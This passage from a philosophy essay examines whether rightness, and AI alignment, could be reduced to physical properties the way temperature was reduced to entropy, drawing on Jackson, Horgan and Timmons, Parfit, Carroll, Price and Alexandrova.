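If the physical facts also fix all the other descriptive facts, rightness is a physical property, though an extremely complicated one.

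Critics have attacked several of the steps. In *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, Williamson (2001) argues that the conclusion needs a stronger and more doubtful form of supervenience than the one Jackson cites. Others reject step 5 because having three straight sides and having three angles seem to be different properties, even though every figure with one has the other. A third objection is that an endless list joined by "or" doesn't describe a real property. Jackson replied that there may be infinitely many ways to arrange hair on a bald head, but nobody finds baldness mysterious.

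Even if every step is correct, the argument doesn't help anyone who wants to measure rightness. We can't carry out step 3 without knowing which acts are right, just as we couldn't list the funny pictures without knowing which were funny. The argument also doesn't tell us which property rightness is identical with, and it gives us no reason to think that property is entropy. Jackson accepted, as *Naturalism and Normativity* notes, that we may still need ethical language in practice.

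Jackson did propose a way to find out. He would look for whatever fits the moral beliefs people would share after removing the inconsistencies in their views and resolving their differences by argument, just as chemists looked for whatever fitted people's shared description of water. But people may never agree, and Jackson conceded that his method would then lead to relativism. And if we count only agreement that people reach by *good* reasoning, the definition contains a value.

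### Moral Twin Earth

The philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons objected mainly to the Cornell realists' account of what moral words refer to. On that account, "water" refers to H₂O because H₂O has guided our use of the word, and "good" likewise refers to whatever property has guided our use of it.

Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where a different substance, XYZ, fills the rivers and people call it "water". Most philosophers agree that the word means something different there, so a visitor from Earth who says "Water is H₂O" and a local who says "Water is XYZ" aren't contradicting each other.

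Horgan and Timmons then imagined a Moral Twin Earth. In the version in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, people's use of "good" is guided on Earth by whether an act produces the most happiness, and on Moral Twin Earth by whether they could will the act as a universal law. Suppose that killing one innocent person would save five. An Earthling calls this good, and a Twin Earthling says it isn't. They certainly seem to be contradicting each other, but on the Cornell account they can't be, because they are talking about different properties.

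Some naturalists accept that the disagreement is an illusion. Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, argues instead that our reaction to the story isn't evidence. What words mean is an empirical question, and being fluent in English doesn't make us experts on an invented language that nobody speaks. This seems a fair criticism of using the story to test theories of meaning.

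It doesn't remove the practical conflict, because one person would still kill to save the five and the other would try to stop the killing. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, imagines a visitor who knows everything about what she ought to do and everything about what she "ought-twin" to do, in the other planet's sense. She still has to decide which to follow, so Clarke-Doane concludes that knowing what we ought to do never settles what to do.

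If Clarke-Doane is right, this is a problem for any theory on which moral claims state facts, physical or not. A defender of such a theory could reply that someone who really knows she ought to do something has no further question to ask. Clarke-Doane answers that she has then closed the question with a commitment rather than another piece of knowledge.

### Parfit's objection

Derek Parfit thought that the facts that matter in ethics are of a completely different kind from those of physics, though he accepted that a physical fact can give us a reason. In *On What Matters* (2011), he imagined someone in a burning hotel who can survive only by jumping into a canal. The fire is a physical event, and it gives the guest a reason to jump. But Parfit argued that the fact that the guest has this reason is not a physical fact, or a natural fact of any other sort.

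Naturalists have answered in two ways. Peter Railton accepted that moral facts might not give everyone a reason to act, as long as most people usually have one. Critics reply that a morality we are free to ignore isn't what people mean by the word. Mark Schroeder tried to show that reasons are natural. On his view, the guest has a reason to jump if jumping would promote something the guest wants. This is plausible for the guest, but it seems to imply that a man who doesn't care about anyone else has no reason to wake the family next door, unless doing so would promote something else he wants.

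Parfit also argued that if a moral claim and a natural claim gave us the same information, saying that they were equivalent would be trivial. But "What maximises happiness is right" is not trivial. Naturalists point out that "Water is H₂O" isn't trivial either. I don't think this settles the matter, since Parfit could say that chemists learned what water is made of, and ask what we would learn about rightness.

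### Why defending naturalism doesn't defend entropy

Most naturalists don't identify goodness with any property studied in physics. Railton holds that what is good for you is what you would want for yourself in your actual situation if you were fully informed. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels terrible and doesn't realise that he is dehydrated. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids, so drinking them is good for him. David Copp identifies goodness with what helps people to cooperate.

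These are psychological and social properties. They may depend entirely on physical facts, just as being worth £10 does. A banknote, a handful of coins and an entry in a bank's computer can all be worth £10, but no economist would try to define that value in thermodynamic terms. Someone could therefore accept all of Railton's and Copp's views on value and still think the thermodynamic definitions cannot work.

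### Why the reduction of temperature worked

Temperature is probably the best comparison for anyone hoping to reduce a value to physics, because people could feel that some things were hotter than others long before they knew about molecules. The reduction of temperature succeeded for three reasons.

Temperature had a clear role. If two bodies touch, heat flows from the one with the higher temperature to the one with the lower until their temperatures are equal.

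Thermometers didn't agree at first, but they came to. A water thermometer marked 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, with even divisions between, reads only about 26 when a mercury thermometer reads 50. The historian Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) how physicists dealt with such conflicts. In the 1840s, Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other, and rejected the types whose thermometers didn't. Lord Kelvin later defined temperature by the efficiency of an ideal engine, which doesn't depend on any particular liquid or gas.

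Laws also connect temperature to many other quantities. If a 25-litre box contains one mole of air at 300 K, we can calculate that its pressure is about 99,800 pascals and that sound travels through it at about 347 metres per second.

Philosophers often say that temperature is the average kinetic energy of molecules, but this is only true of some systems. In a gas of single atoms such as helium, the average kinetic energy is

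(3/2)kT ≈ 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K.

The radiation inside a hot oven has a temperature too, although it contains no molecules. Its energy per cubic metre is proportional to T⁴, so doubling the energy raises the temperature by only 19%, whereas doubling the kinetic energy of the helium doubles its temperature. A more general definition covers both:

1/T = ∂S/∂E

This is the rate at which a system's entropy rises as it gains energy, with its volume and contents fixed. If one joule moves from a body at 400 K to one at 300 K, the first loses 1/400 of a joule per kelvin and the second gains 1/300. Total entropy rises, which is why heat flows in that direction. When the temperatures are equal, moving a little more energy no longer raises the total. The definition therefore explains the role that temperature already had. (Alice and Bob disagreed about the entropy of mixing two gases, but they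 would agree on the temperature, because the disputed amount doesn't change with energy.)

### Does alignment pass the same test?

Neural networks and systems of hand-written rules could both be aligned, but that variety doesn't prevent alignment from being a physical property. Temperature is a physical property, and a helium balloon and an oven full of radiation can have the same temperature.

Alignment's role is only partly clear. We expect an aligned system to do what people intend even when nobody is watching, but as LaCroix pointed out, we also have to say whose intentions count. Temperature's role has no such gap, because heat flows in the same direction for everyone.

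The instruments don't agree well. Fadli's entropy can't distinguish the reliable adviser from the quack, but a count of aligned answers can. Kim's raters hardly agreed on which answers had collapsed. Better instruments may help, as they did with temperature, but Regnault never had to settle a dispute about what ought to be done. Two people could know everything about a chatbot's answer and still disagree about whether the chatbot should have broken a confidence to prevent harm.

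Alignment also has few laws. Researchers have found some regularities. For example, optimising a learned reward too hard eventually makes a model worse. But nobody can calculate how a system will behave in a new situation from a single alignment score, as we can calculate the speed of sound in air from the temperature.

Whether a system does what its operator intends is a factual question, and scientists may one day explain the answer in terms of what happens in the operator's brain and in the machine. That includes the case of the robot that picks a lock for a burglar. Whether the robot *ought* to help the burglar is a different question, and Parfit gave a reason to doubt that the temperature model applies to it. He thought the old concept of heat meant roughly "whatever property melts ice and burns skin", which left a gap that physicists could fill by finding the property. He didn't think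 the concept of what we ought to do has such a gap.

### What physicists and philosophers of physics say

The physicist Sean Carroll denies that science can settle moral questions. His blog post *You Can't Derive Ought from Is* (Preposterous Universe, 2010) replies to the writer Sam Harris, who had argued that science can discover what is good for people. Carroll gives three reasons to think that no experiment could do this.

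People disagree about what well-being is, even when they aren't confused. They also disagree about whether morality is about maximising it. Carroll imagines scientists drugging a person unconscious and putting their brain into exactly the state of someone who is healthy, in love and eating a hot-fudge sundae. He asks whether this would be just as good as the real thing.

Third, no measurement can determine how to add up the well-being of different people. Suppose one policy gives two people scores of 9 and 1, and another gives them 4 each. The first has the higher ordinary average, 5 against 4, but the second has the higher geometric mean, 4 against 3, and no experiment could show which average to use. Boltzmann made a similar complaint about Ostwald's squares.

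This is a strong argument against a *science* of morality, but it doesn't prove that there are no moral facts. It is true that there is no largest even number, though no experiment could show it. In *Reality Realism*, Carroll argues that only the physical world is real. He thinks that "2 + 2 = 4" usefully summarises what happens with objects such as apples, and doesn't describe a separate realm of numbers. In his account of morality, creatures that care what happens around them are more likely to survive, and intelligent creatures then organise their feelings of approval and disapproval into judgements of right and wrong. He still thinks that people who disagree can talk and look for common ground.

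The philosopher Huw Price thinks the search for values among physical things may start from the mistaken assumption that the word "good" must work like the word "copper", by standing for something in the world. This assumption leads to what he calls a "placement problem", the question of where to fit values, numbers or meanings into the world of physics. Price suggests that we first study what people use the word "good" for, which might be to coordinate their behaviour or to settle on a plan. If we can explain that, we may not need to find a physical property for "good" to stand for.

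Jenann Ismael, a philosopher of physics, develops this idea in her paper "Naturalism on the Sydney Plan". Jackson's method, called the Canberra Plan after the city where he worked, is to look for the thing that fits a concept. The Sydney Plan, named after the city where Price was then based, is to explain how creatures like us came to use the concept and what it does for us. Such an explanation can be fully scientific without defining the concept. But it wouldn't tell us which values to hold, since we could explain how people came to use the word "heretic" without endorsing its use.

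The physicist Carlo Rovelli comes closest to a physical definition, but he defines meaning rather than goodness. In "Meaning = Information + Evolution" (2016), he proposes that a correlation between an organism and its surroundings is meaningful if it helps the organism survive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's scrambling test measures something similar. Rovelli presents this as a physical basis for meaning, not a full account of human thought. His proposal does not answer Kripke's question of what makes one use of a word correct and another incorrect.

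### Measures that admit their values

A measurement can be useful even if it depends on value judgements. Anna Alexandrova, a philosopher of science, studies how social scientists measure well-being. She calls a finding such as "Long commutes reduce well-being" a mixed claim. Researchers can test this claim because it is about cause and effect, but the test depends on a view about what it is for a life to go well. Someone who measures well-being by daily mood could get a different result from someone who measures it by whether people achieve their goals.

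Alexandrova thinks scientists shouldn't avoid mixed claims, because we need to know what makes people's lives better or worse. She thinks such claims can be objective if researchers make the value judgements in their measures explicit, check whether the results hold under other reasonable judgements, and consult the people affected when the results don't hold.

An alignment score could work the same way. Suppose a company tests three chatbots against two standards, one giving more weight to privacy and the other to preventing harm.

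| Chatbot | Privacy standard | Harm-prevention standard |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 88 |
| B | 80 | 65 |
| C | 60 | 82 |

Chatbot A ranks first by both standards, so the company can pick it without deciding which standard to use. If only B and C were available, the company would have to decide how much privacy matters, and Alexandrova would want it to ask the people whose secrets the chatbot will hold.
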